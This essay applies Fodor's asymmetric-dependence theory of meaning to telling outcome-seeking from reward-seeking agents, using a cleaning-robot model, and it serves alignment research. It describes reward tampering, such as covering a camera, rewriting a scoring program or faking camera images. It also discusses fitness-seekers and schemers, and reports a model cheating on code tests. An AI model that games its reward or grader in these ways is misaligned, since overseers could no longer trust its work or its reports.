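# Asymmetric counterfactual dependence as a test of whether a goal concerns outcomes or reward

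## The problem of telling a goal about outcomes from a goal about reward

A designer who wants an agent to bring about some state of the world, the *outcome*, can train it with a signal that normally accompanies that state, the *reward*. An agent that has learned to produce the outcome reliably has usually also learned to produce the reward reliably, so its behaviour fits a goal about the outcome and a goal about the reward equally well. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated a problem of the same form, which is how to determine what a mental symbol means when several different things cause it. Jerry Fodor's idea of asymmetric dependence, proposed in that debate, suggests a way to tell the two kinds of goal apart.

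Suppose a camera on the ceiling photographs the floor that a robot cleans, a program scores each photograph for how clean the floor looks, and the score is the robot's reward. After enough training, the robot sweeps up crumbs, mops spills and goes back for the corners it missed. Someone who watches it for a month could say that its goal is a clean floor, that its goal is a high score, or that its goal is to get either one. All three descriptions predict the same behavior on an ordinary day.

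A robot that wants a clean floor and a robot that wants a high score act differently in unusual situations, provided they notice what is unusual. Suppose somebody tapes a picture of a spotless floor over the lens of the camera used to score the floor, so the score stays high even if the floor is dirty. The clean-floor robot still has a reason to sweep, but the high-score robot doesn't. A robot that wants either one also has no reason to sweep, because its score is already high. If somebody unplugs the camera instead, the clean-floor robot sweeps and the high-score robot has nothing to gain by sweeping. The either-one robot now sweeps too, because it can still get a clean floor. In each case the either-one robot acts like one of the other two, so neither case alone can distinguish all three goals.

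Choices are easier to observe than goals, so it is convenient to work with dispositions. An *outcome-directed disposition* is the agent's tendency to choose what it expects to bring about the outcome, and a *reward-directed disposition* is its tendency to choose what it expects to bring about the reward. The robot may well have both, and one may exist only because of the other. It may pursue clean floors because it expects a score for them, and only as long as it does, or it may pursue high scores because they are a sign of clean floors.

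### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher who held that thinking is computation over mental representations, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* lists as one of his two most influential theories. If thoughts consist of symbols in the head, those symbols must get their meaning from something. A red octagon at a crossroads gets its meaning from social convention, but symbols in the head can't. According to causal theories of content, a symbol in the head means dog because dogs cause it to occur.

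In that simple form, the causal theory cannot account for mistakes. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of a symbol “X” (say, the firing of some group of neurons) that occurs when its owner sees a dog, but also when the owner sees a fox far off in poor light. We would naturally say that “X” means “dog” and that the owner has mistaken the fox for a dog. But both animals cause “X”, so a causal theorist needs a reason to prefer this interpretation to one on which “X” means “dog or fox” and the owner has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

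Fodor (1984) gave the general form of this argument in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Suppose occurrences of a symbol R usually come from situations of type S and occasionally from situations of type T. If R represents whatever it correlates with, the best candidate for what it represents is "S or T", because R correlates better with the disjunction than with S or T alone. The occurrences of R that come from T, which were supposed to be errors, would then count as true.

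The problem remains even if the fox route is unreliable. As Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, a detailed enough description of the circumstances will turn any actual mistake into a reliable connection, and in any case people do make the same mistakes systematically, such as taking shrews for mice. The problem also remains if a second cause has never operated. Fodor discusses an example from Fred Dretske, who proposed another causal theory, in which a planet has both water and a look-alike liquid. Dretske held that a person who learned the word "water" there from samples of only one of the liquids would still have a belief about either liquid, since the other would have prompted the word had it turned up. The robot is in a similar position if nobody ever covered its camera during training.

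Something other than a cow can cause the symbol for cows even when nobody has misidentified anything. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian observes that the thought that platypuses aren't mammals may lead someone to the thought that cows are. The thought about platypuses has then caused the symbol for cows. If a theory counted every cause of a symbol as part of its meaning, this symbol would mean “cow or platypus-thought”.

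### Why normal conditions and training periods do not solve it

One remedy is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. Foxes do not trigger the dog symbol in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way, so its meaning excludes them. According to Cummins, Fodor favoured this remedy for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to it, most of them Fodor's own. If only dogs trigger “X” in good light, the symbol could mean “dog”, but it could also mean “dog in good light”. Even if it means “dog” in good light, it could still mean “dog or fox” in bad light, where both animals trigger it. Unwanted causes can also operate under normal conditions, as when the question “What kind of animal is named Fido?” brings dogs to mind.

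Fodor suspected that talk of normal conditions seems plausible because people think of cases where they already know what something is for. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, everyone takes the reading as a false indication of "no voltage", not a true indication of "no voltage or corroded terminals", because they know what the maker intended the meter to measure. He compared the meter with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. The coin is not for measuring anything, so there is no reason to say that its diameter represents one temperature while the other is a background condition.

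Some philosophers use natural selection to explain purposes without appealing to anyone's intentions, but selection does not favor one description of a purpose over another that fits the same successes equally well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, some rabbits have neurons that fire at dogs and make the rabbit freeze, and those rabbits leave more offspring. But the same neurons fire at anything that looks like a dog, and a rabbit that freezes at dog look-alikes survives just as well. Defenders of the evolutionary view answer that dogs, not look-alikes, eat rabbits. Their critics reply that by this standard the neurons should mean "predator of such and such a kind" rather than "dog".

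Dretske's own remedy was to separate learning a symbol from using it afterward. While a person learns “X”, a teacher makes sure that only clearly seen dogs are paired with it. That period fixes the meaning, so any fox that triggers “X” later does so falsely. Fodor doubted that learning ever stops at a definite point, and he noted that the proposal covers only symbols that people learn. His main objection was that it ignores what would have happened if a fox had appeared in poor light on the last day of training. The fox would have triggered “X” then too, so the training connected “X” with “dog or fox”, and the proposal still doesn't explain why a later fox triggers “X” falsely.

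Fodor suggested a reply on Dretske's behalf, which is that the teacher would have corrected the pupil who said "dog" at the fox. But he thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept it. The reply makes meaning depend on the teacher's intention to reward only the responses that dogs cause, rather than on a connection between symbol and world, and intentions are among the things a theory of meaning has to explain.

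This passage is the part of the 1984 paper closest to the robot's case, but the problem is worse for the robot than for Dretske's pupil. The teacher would at least have corrected the pupil's response to a fox, whereas the camera would have triggered the reward for a picture taped over its lens at any point in training. Appealing to what the designer meant to reward doesn't help, because every trained agent would then have the goal its designer intended by definition, and nobody could even state the worry that training had produced a different goal.

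### Fodor's three conditions

Fodor published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990). He gave up the search for special circumstances in which only dogs cause the dog symbol. The symbol has many causes in all sorts of circumstances, he argued, and what matters is how those causes stand to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the core of the theory, “X” means X if three conditions hold:

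1. It is a law that Xs cause “X”s.
2. If anything other than Xs actually causes “X”s, then its doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' doing so.
3. That dependence is synchronic: it holds at a given moment, and is not a matter of one connection having grown out of another.

A “law” here can have exceptions. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam compares Fodor's laws to those of geology, such as the law that rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another, other things being equal. Such laws still support claims about what would happen if things were different.

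One thing depends asymmetrically on another when it could not occur without the other, but the other could occur without it. Course notes on Fodor from Lancaster University illustrate this with paging and naming. Nobody could page a person in a hotel lobby if people had no names, but people could have names even if paging did not exist. Boghossian's first approximation applies the condition to the causes of a symbol: if Xs lost the power to cause the symbol, everything else would lose it too, but any other cause could lose that power without Xs losing it.

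For dogs and foxes, the first condition is easy to grant, since dogs cause “X”s with some regularity. The second depends on what would happen if either animal stopped causing “X”s. If dogs stopped, foxes would stop too, because foxes cause “X”s only when the symbol's owner mistakes them for dogs. If foxes stopped, perhaps because the owner had learned to tell them from dogs, dogs would still cause “X”s. The fox connection therefore depends on the dog connection and not the other way round. If this is so at the time in question, the third condition also holds, and the symbol means “dog”.

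Under these conditions, “X” cannot mean “fox”, because dogs would still cause “X”s if foxes did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it cannot mean “dog or fox” either, because the law that dogs or foxes cause “X”s holds only because dogs cause them. If the law about dogs failed, the wider law would fail too, but the law about dogs could hold without the wider one. The theory still allows for symbols that really are disjunctive. Cummins explains that in those symbols, neither connection depends on the other. This matters for the robot, because its goal might really be “clean floor or high score”.

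Fodor disliked defining laws with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if something else were, but he used them because he had nothing better. In some possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, people use the sound “cow” for cats, so cats cause “cow”s and cows do not. The formulation Boghossian quotes allows for this. It requires that some world in which only cows cause “cow”s be nearer to the actual world than any world in which other things cause “cow”s and cows do not. The requirement therefore concerns the smallest change that would break a connection, and what else that change would break. Much of the later dispute over the theory is about which change is smallest.

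Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* reproduces the 1990 list, which adds that Xs actually cause some “X”s and that other things actually cause some too. The second addition states what Fodor called robustness, that a symbol keeps its meaning although many different things cause it. If only Xs ever caused “X”s, there would be no other causal connection to depend on that one, and the asymmetric dependence condition would hold trivially.

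### Why the dependence must hold at a moment

The third condition excludes dependence that is only historical, and Pavlov's dogs show why it is needed. Food makes a dog salivate. After enough pairings of food with a bell, the bell makes it salivate too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, and food did not get its effect from the bell. If historical dependence counted, the second condition would hold, and salivation would mean food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the discussion of this case to Fodor's 1987 book, treats that as plainly the wrong result. Salivation may be a sign that food is present, as smoke is a sign of fire, but it isn't a thought about food and cannot be false.

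The synchronic condition, by contrast, requires that if food stopped making the dog salivate now, the bell would immediately stop making it salivate too. If the bell now works independently of the food, it would keep its effect and the condition does not hold, regardless of which response the dog acquired first. Experiments on animals can settle whether a conditioned response does work independently in this way.

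A person might come to apply "X" to dogs only by observing foxes. The connection between "X" and dogs would then depend historically on the connection between "X" and foxes, but nobody would want "X" to mean "fox" for that reason. Cummins puts Fodor's position in terms of current dispositions. On this account, the meaning of a person's symbols for mice and shrews depends on which connection is primary in that person now, however the person learned them. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a doctoral dissertation from Michigan State University, identifies this as the difference between Fodor and Dretske, since Fodor looks to dependencies that hold at a given time and Dretske looks to the origin of a function.

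The condition matters a great deal for trained agents. The robot tends to go for clean floors because clean floors brought it reward in training. On a historical reading, every agent trained by reward would therefore have a goal about reward, whatever its current dispositions. On the synchronic reading, the training history leaves the question open, because a disposition that reward created may now persist without it, or may disappear once the agent stops expecting reward.

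### What the conditions claim, and in which terms

Fodor offered the three conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so a symbol that fails them may still mean X for some other reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he didn't call them necessary. A mental plus sign has no causal connection to the addition function, which is an abstract object, and there are no unicorns to cause thoughts of unicorns. Such symbols surely have meaning, so they must get at least some of it in another way.

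Fodor also required that the conditions contain no term that presupposes meaning. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else," he wrote, in a passage that Boghossian quotes. He expected a complete list of the basic properties of the physical world to include charge and spin but not aboutness, so he wanted to explain aboutness through facts of another kind. Paul Grice had explained what a speaker means by what the speaker intends an audience to recognise. That may be correct, but it leaves the content of the intention unexplained. For the same reason, Fodor's requirement ruled out appealing to a teacher who means to reward only the right answers. Fodor thought that laws and dependencies among laws met the requirement, although critics have questioned whether the dependencies could hold unless the symbols already meant something.

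### Reward and outcome as fox and dog

Fodor wrote his conditions for symbols, so applying them to goals is a reconstruction, but the parallel is close. Dogs and foxes both trigger the symbol for dogs, so "dog or fox" fits every occurrence of it. Similarly, a cleaning robot's behaviour reliably produces both a clean floor and a high score, so "clean floor or high score" fits everything it does on an ordinary day. More observation of the same sort would not settle either case, and the way forward is to ask which connection would remain if the other were broken.

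To apply Fodor's account to goals, we have to replace his two causal laws with the two dispositions. A symbol's causes come before it, but a clean floor comes after the sweeping and so cannot cause it. At most, an expectation of a clean floor or of a score moves the robot to sweep.

The other change is in what the inquirer knows at the start. In Fodor's example, everybody agrees that “X” means dog, and the theory has to explain why. With the robot, nobody knows yet whether the goal is the clean floor or the score. Its designer will be inclined to treat the clean floor as the counterpart of the dog and the score as the counterpart of the fox, and to call it a malfunction when the robot settles for a picture taped over the lens. But if the robot sweeps only for the score, then the high score is the counterpart of the dog, and clean floors attract the robot only because they have brought high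 scores in its experience.

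## The test stated for goals, with a worked example

In Fodor's theory the world causes the symbol, whereas a goal causes behaviour that changes the world. If somebody switches the robot off halfway through sweeping, the floor never gets clean, although the robot had the goal all along. So we can't tell what a goal is about by listing its causes.

A goal causes behaviour only in combination with beliefs. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that steer an agent towards whatever is likely to achieve them and that combine with what the agent knows about the world. Somebody who wants to avoid injury, and then learns that regular stretching helps, will start to stretch. The goal is the same, but a new belief has linked it to a new action. When an agent's beliefs about what leads to what change, its goal should determine which of its actions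 change, so an observer can use those changes as evidence about the goal.

### Two ways to adapt the theory

One way is to apply Fodor's theory unchanged to a symbol inside the goal. Suppose some pattern of activity in the robot stands for a clean floor. Clean floors trigger the pattern, and so do photographs of clean floors. Crumbs may trigger it too, if seeing them makes the robot think of how the floor should look. The pattern still means "clean floor" as long as photographs and crumbs would stop triggering it if clean floors did, but clean floors would still trigger it if photographs and crumbs stopped. It then doesn't matter that the outcome lies in the future, because the goal gets its meaning from a symbol that already has one.

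A theory of what a robot's symbols mean doesn't tell us which goal the robot has. A robot that wants only a high score also needs a symbol for clean floors, because it has to know that clean floors get high scores. It could have the same symbols, with the same meanings, as a robot that wants a clean floor. The two robots differ in which symbol moves them to act. To apply the theory, somebody would also have to find the symbols first, and a trained agent may not contain a separate one for reward.

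The other way, which the rest of this discussion uses, is to apply the asymmetry to the agent's dispositions instead of the causes of a symbol. The test is then whether the agent's pursuit of reward depends on its pursuit of the outcome, or the reverse. This directly concerns what motivates the agent, and an observer can apply it to anything whose choices are visible.

The test does not explain aboutness through facts of another kind, as Fodor hoped to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the recurring problem of causal theories as the threat that they presuppose the meaning they are supposed to explain. This test presupposes meaning openly, because both dispositions depend on what the agent *expects*, and an expectation is already about something. The test takes the content of the agent's beliefs for granted and uses it to work out the content of its goals, so it is no help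 to anyone who doubts that the robot has beliefs about floors. It also compares only the two candidate goals that somebody has thought to name. One might also object that it merely restates the difference between ends and means, which needs separate discussion.

### The conditions

Rewritten for dispositions, Fodor's conditions come out as follows. The wording is a reconstruction and not Fodor's. An agent's goal concerns the outcome rather than the reward if:

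1. The agent pursues the outcome.
2. If it stopped pursuing the outcome, it would stop pursuing the reward.
3. If it stopped pursuing the reward, it would go on pursuing the outcome.
4. All this is true of the agent as it is now, however it came to have its dispositions.

Conversely, an agent's goal concerns the reward if the agent pursues the reward, would stop pursuing the outcome if it stopped pursuing the reward, and would keep pursuing the reward even if it stopped pursuing the outcome. Again, these conditions must hold at the time in question. An agent that meets them is a *reward-seeker*.

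Like Fodor's original conditions, these are meant to be sufficient but not necessary. An agent that cares separately about clean floors and high scores clearly has a goal about clean floors, but it fails both sets of conditions because it would keep pursuing either one if it stopped pursuing the other.

A robot that loses one means of achieving an outcome has not "stopped pursuing" it if the disposition to pursue it remains. Suppose the robot can either scrub the floor or polish it, and somebody hides the scrubbing brush. A robot that wants a clean floor may now polish instead, hoping to get some of the dirt off. It is still pursuing the outcome by the only means left. An observer who assumed that it had stopped pursuing the outcome when it stopped scrubbing could mistake the polishing for a pursuit of reward that had outlasted its pursuit of the outcome.

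### A robot with two weights

A small model makes the conditions easier to check. The robot has two chores available. Polishing is certain to raise the score, because the camera picks up shine, but it may or may not remove any dirt. Scrubbing is certain to make the floor clean, but the camera may or may not register the difference. Four numbers describe the robot's view of the matter:

- *a* is the weight it puts on a clean floor (the outcome).
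- *b* is the weight it puts on a high score (the reward).
- *p* is its credence, meaning its degree of belief from 0 to 1, that polishing also makes the floor clean.
- *q* is its credence that scrubbing also raises the score.

Polishing is then worth *b* + *ap* to the robot, which is the full weight of the score plus the weight of a clean floor times the chance of getting one. Scrubbing is worth *a* + *bq*. Each chore uses *c* in battery and time. The robot considers the chores on separate occasions and does a chore if it is worth more than *c*.

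Let *p* and *q* both be 0.9, so that outcome and reward nearly always come together, and let *c* be 0.2. Suppose four robots have different weights (*a*, *b*). The first cares only about clean floors (1, 0), the second only about scores (0, 1), the third about both equally (0.5, 0.5), and the fourth mostly about clean floors and slightly about scores (0.9, 0.1). Each cell of the table lists the value of polishing, then the value of scrubbing.

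| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Link intact | Link broken (*p* = *q* = 0) | Link intact, *a* set to 0 | Link intact, *b* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90, 1.00 | 0, 1.00 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00, 0.90 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.90 | 0, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.81, 0.90 |

While the link is intact, every robot does both chores, because every number in that column is far above 0.2. An observer would therefore learn nothing about the four robots' weights from watching them, no matter how long.

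Now suppose the robots find out that polish only covers the dirt and that the camera cannot detect scrubbing. Both credences fall to 0. The first robot stops polishing and keeps scrubbing, while the second stops scrubbing and keeps polishing. The robot with equal weights still does both, since each chore is still worth 0.5 to it.

The last two columns keep the link and remove one of the weights instead. When the first robot loses its interest in clean floors, it stops doing either chore. It pursued the score only because of that interest, as condition 2 requires. Likewise, the score-seeking robot drops both chores when it loses its interest in scores. The robot with equal weights still does both chores whichever weight it loses, which makes it the counterpart of a symbol that really does mean "dog or fox".

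Condition 3 is harder to check from the table. For the first robot, *b* is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and the robot keeps polishing because it still believes that polishing cleans. Changing that belief instead would end its pursuit of the score. Similarly, the owner of the dog symbol only had to learn to tell foxes from dogs.

In this model, the two kinds of change must give the same result. Breaking the link reduces the worth of polishing to *b*, and so does setting *a* to 0. In both cases the robot keeps polishing only if *b* is greater than *c*. Likewise, it keeps scrubbing only if *a* is greater than *c*, whether the link breaks or *b* is set to 0. The results can differ in real agents, because an agent may fail to notice that the link has broken, or a change that weakens one of its weights may also weaken the other.

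### A small weight on reward

The robot with weights (0.9, 0.1) cares about scores, but when polishing carries a penalty of 0.2, it behaves exactly like the robot that doesn't. It stops polishing when the link breaks, because 0.10 is less than 0.2, and it does nothing without its weight on clean floors. It therefore passes as purely outcome-directed unless the penalty is below 0.1. At a penalty of 0.05, it polishes a dirty floor just to raise the score.

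So when a robot pursues only the outcome at cost *c*, the observer learns that *b* is at most *c*, not that *b* is 0. Chores with a lower cost give a tighter limit. A bigger reward would also work. If the camera awarded five times the usual score for polishing, the last robot would value polishing at 0.5 and do it at the original cost. This seems to me the important case in practice, since an agent that ignores small rewards may still pursue a very large one.

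The numbers have no meaning on their own. Abel and Ho point out that two sets of rewards or utilities can assign quite different values to the same state of affairs and still express the same preferences. Doubling *a*, *b* and *c* together would leave every choice as it was. A weight of 0.1 is small only relative to the drawbacks of doing the chores and to what else the robot cares about.

### What each result supports

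An observer who breaks the link can get one of four results. The middle column shows what each result implies in the model, provided the agent has noticed the break.

| What the agent still pursues | In the model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome | *a* is above *c*, *b* is not | The goal concerns the outcome. Any separate interest in reward is too weak to cover the cost. |
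| Only the reward | *b* is above *c*, *a* is not | The agent is a reward-seeker, apart from any interest in the outcome too weak to cover the cost. |
| Both | *a* and *b* are both above *c* | The agent has two goals, and neither depends on the other. |
| Neither | Neither *a* nor *b* is above *c* | No verdict. Neither goal is worth the cost by itself. |

The result "both" has two other explanations. The agent may not have noticed the break, so it still acts on its old credences of 0.9 and does both chores whatever its weights are. Or it may be acting from habit. Abel and Ho separate goals from habits because habits may not be rational, and a robot that polishes and scrubs by routine would continue even after either chore stopped serving a purpose.

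"Both" also covers the either-one robot. When only one chore is available, it will do that chore, just as the robot with equal weights will. They differ when both chores are available on the same day. After polishing, the robot with equal weights still has 0.5 to gain from scrubbing, while the either-one robot has met its goal and stops.

A result of "neither" doesn't show that the agent had no goal. If the cost rises to 0.6, the robot with equal weights does both chores while the link is intact, because each is worth 0.95, but stops doing them when the link is broken, because each is then worth only 0.5. It cares about clean floors and about scores, but not enough about either to do a chore for that alone. An agent that wanted the two only in combination would also stop, as would one that the change had confused.

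### Training history and present dependence

The model shows how condition 4 applies to an agent whose dispositions came from reward. Suppose training has given the robot the weights (1, 0). If somebody unplugs the camera today, *q* falls to 0 but scrubbing is still worth 1, so the disposition that reward produced no longer depends on reward.

No agent could meet Fodor's requirement that the dependent connection break at once, because an agent needs time to find out that the link has broken and work out what follows. In terms of the model, a more usable standard is to let the agent revise its beliefs (*p* and *q*) while its weights (*a* and *b*) stay fixed. If it then gives up the outcome, its pursuit of the outcome depended on reward. If it gives up the outcome only after its weights have changed, it has acquired a new goal, and its behaviour is poor evidence about the old one.

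Steve Byrnes's picture of training in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* shows why this matters. He divides a certain kind of agent into a planner, which acts on its desires, and a simple process he calls a demon, which edits those desires to match the rewards that arrive. If the planner values something at 10 and the reward for it turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. Together they form a system that maximises reward, but the planner itself plans for whatever it currently desires, which is generally something other than reward.

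On the first day with the camera unplugged, the robot's planner wants a clean floor, so the robot scrubs. Because no score arrives, the demon lowers the desire a little, and after a month of this the robot may have stopped scrubbing. If it has, an observer who looked only at the end of the month would wrongly conclude that it had been cleaning for the score. The robot's first choices after it finds out about the break are better evidence, as are its later choices if somebody has switched off the learning.

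Byrnes also explains how an agent can continue to want an outcome after it learns about reward. The demon acts only when reward differs from what the agent predicted. A child learns early that candy brings a certain reward, and her desire for candy then predicts that reward well. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too. Because the reward is already predicted, the demon has nothing to correct, and she doesn't automatically come to want the signals. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". He treats it as one consideration among several, and allows for both a weak drive towards reward (wanting more of it, other things equal) and a strong one (caring about nothing else). In the model, *a* and *b* are both positive for the weak drive, and the strong drive is (0, 1).

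In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx likewise distinguishes reward as the signal that updates an agent from reward as what the agent pursues. On this view, biological reward signals are evidence about a more basic value, as retinal signals are evidence about distance, and the mind pursues that value. If so, an animal's deepest goal may be neither the outcome nor the reward that an experimenter compares.

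### Does training by reward produce reward-seekers?

The best-known argument that it need not is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is about reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In a later note, he limited the argument to methods that directly adjust an agent to make rewarded actions more likely, without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash, cans and how to grip things. Later the AI learns that the button delivers the reward. Turner asks why the AI would then want to press it. Its training strengthened thoughts about trash, not thoughts about getting reward, so it has no desire for reward that pressing the button would satisfy.

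Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. This is the disjunction problem arising in training. He adds that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

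Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. That choice breaks the link between the two, but it compares *b* with *a* rather than with the cost. A robot with weights (0.6, 0.4) would choose the clean floor and so not count as a reward optimizer, even though it would polish a dirty floor for the score if that were the only chore. This difference matters for Turner's conclusion because he expects generally intelligent agents trained this way to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, like the robot with weights (0.9, 0.1). He even thinks that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

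In the discussion under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing what it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour the first policy. The two would do equally well only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings. It can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will rate highest. In terms of the model, *p* and *q* are never quite 1 in real training, and a robot that cares about the score gains some advantage whenever polish raises the score without removing dirt.

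Byrnes replied that a training method can favour one policy even when another earns slightly more reward. But he would have softened Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He thought that after the first few rewarded successes, the agent might come to want to succeed at the task, to get the reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Turner noted that if an agent learns many tasks, all of them could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only mazes would strengthen its thoughts about mazes. *Physics of RL* (2026) develops a mathematical toy model in which sufficiently diverse training eventually makes reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is rare at the start. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this requires what the agent learns in one environment to carry over to the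 others. The model shows how reward-seeking could emerge, but does not establish whether it has done so in any existing system.

Language models raise a further problem for Turner's argument. His trash-collecting AI has no thoughts about reward while its first desires are forming, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it weakens his argument. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives some support to this objection with a toy model in which what an agent learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. If reasoning about reward is among them, training can strengthen it.

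Some agents pursue reward by design. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports the writer Gwern's objection that the same is true of a broad range of training algorithms. For other agents, Olli Järviniemi's position in a review of *Reward is not the optimization target* seems the most defensible. He agrees with Turner that being trained with reward does not by definition make an agent pursue it, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, citing how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests meant to check its code. An observer who knows that an agent was trained with reward therefore still has to find out from its choices how much weight it now puts on reward.

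## Choosing which rewards and outcomes to compare

So far the robot's reward has been a single thing, a high score. But once the program has scored the photograph, a file stores the score as a number, and the training method uses that number to change the robot's own program. On an ordinary day, each step leads to the next:

sweeping → clean floor → clean-looking photograph → high score → high stored number → change to the robot's program

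A robot that wanted any of the last five would sweep. The test compares only named candidates, so an observer must name them first.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward process in much the same way. They separate the state of the world from the observation that reaches the reward function, and the function from the reward it outputs. An agent can therefore get unearned reward by tampering with the function or with its input. In one of their examples, an agent whose task is to bring diamonds to a goal area can add fake diamonds to its camera image. The distinction matters for our list because a robot that wants a clean-looking photograph might tape a picture over the lens but has no reason to rewrite the scoring program, while a robot that wants a high score could do either.

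### Where to break the chain

Suppose somebody arranges for one item in the chain to turn out well whatever the robot does, and the robot knows this. The later items then follow as usual. The table shows which robots would still have a reason to sweep if each wanted only one thing.

| What somebody arranges | Robots that still have a reason to sweep |
|---|---|
| A picture of a clean floor covers the lens | Those that want a clean floor |
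| The scoring program gives every photograph full marks | Those that want a clean floor or a clean-looking photograph |
| The file records the highest number whatever the score | Those that want a clean floor, a clean-looking photograph or a high score |
| The manufacturer makes the same change to the robot's program whatever the stored number | All except those that want the change to the program |

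An observer who leaves a possible reward off the list can mistake a reward-directed system for an outcome-directed one. For example, an observer who counts only the stored number as reward will fix that number, see the robot keep sweeping, and conclude that it wants a clean floor. But a robot that wants a high score would keep sweeping too. Similarly, if developers tell a language model that wants its grader's approval that nobody will record today's rewards, it will work as carefully as before, because the grader will still judge its answers. It will seem outcome-directed, even though it would give a wrong answer if it expected the grader to prefer one.

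If a robot is rewarded for photographs that show a clean floor, covering the lens is a better first step towards reward than sweeping, because it keeps every later piece of litter out of the photographs. A robot that sweeps anyway must have a goal that a clean-looking photograph doesn't satisfy.

A cleaning robot that wants something other than reward may not want a clean floor, so the observer also needs a list of outcomes to compare. The robot may want its owner to be pleased, or it may want crumbs in its dustbin. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives an example like Turner's red object: a model trained to collect gold coins may want round gold things in general, if coins are the only ones it sees. The observer could distinguish these two goals by testing whether the model also collects a gold medal, but not by tampering with the reward.

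### Fitness-seekers

The list for a language model starts with completing the task and getting the grader's approval, and continues with what that approval leads to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that people who worry about reward-seeking AI should take several neighbouring goals just as seriously. It uses the term *fitness-seekers* for agents that want training to select them, or want something that leads closely to selection. It describes three main kinds:

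- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants a high return for the action it is taking now. The return at time *t* is the sum of later rewards, *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a discount that usually makes distant rewards count for less.
- A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to influence what the AI does once its developer puts it to work, even if that means giving up reward.

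Redwood Research also counts an agent as a reward-seeker if it wants something just before the reward in the causal chain, such as the score a reward model would assign.

The argument that these goals are about equally plausible comes from what Redwood Research calls the behavioral selection model, a causal graph that connects the actions a motivation produces now with the influence it will have on the AI's behaviour in deployment. Actions affect reward, reward affects return, and return affects which motivations training strengthens. A motivation is fit to the extent that its actions lead to it having influence in deployment.

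Fitness-seekers aim at this influence or at something shortly before it. Schemers aim at something the influence would bring them, such as long-term power, so they also try to get selected. A mixture of more distant motivations, which Redwood Research calls a kludge, can produce the same behaviour without any goal about selection. Training acts on behaviour, and all three families can behave in nearly the fittest way, so training has little basis for favouring one over another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training also cannot penalise a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants.

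Something other than fitness must then determine which motivation emerges. Redwood Research thinks that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge. It also thinks that schemers may lose out to fitness-seekers, because schemers need an extra step of reasoning from their long-term goal to the need for selection. *Scheming AIs* gives some weight to the opposing argument that a great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, whereas only fairly specific goals earn high reward without it. None of these arguments is strong enough to justify leaving a candidate off the list.

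Some candidates are hard to tell apart even when all are on the list. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so seeking return and seeking reward usually lead to the same behaviour. Reward and influence are easier to separate. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated container. An agent that wants only reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker should decline, because it expects developers not to deploy an AI that maximises its reward this way. However, the AI may not believe the offer.

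Another candidate is an assistant that wants to do what the user wants but believes that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would act much like a reward-seeker until somebody corrected that belief.

### Causal influence diagrams

Lists like these are easier to check as diagrams. In a causal influence diagram, as Everitt and colleagues explain, a square represents an agent's decision, a diamond represents the utility it tries to maximise, and a circle, called a chance node, represents anything else that may vary. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows, which lead into squares, show what the agent knows when it decides.

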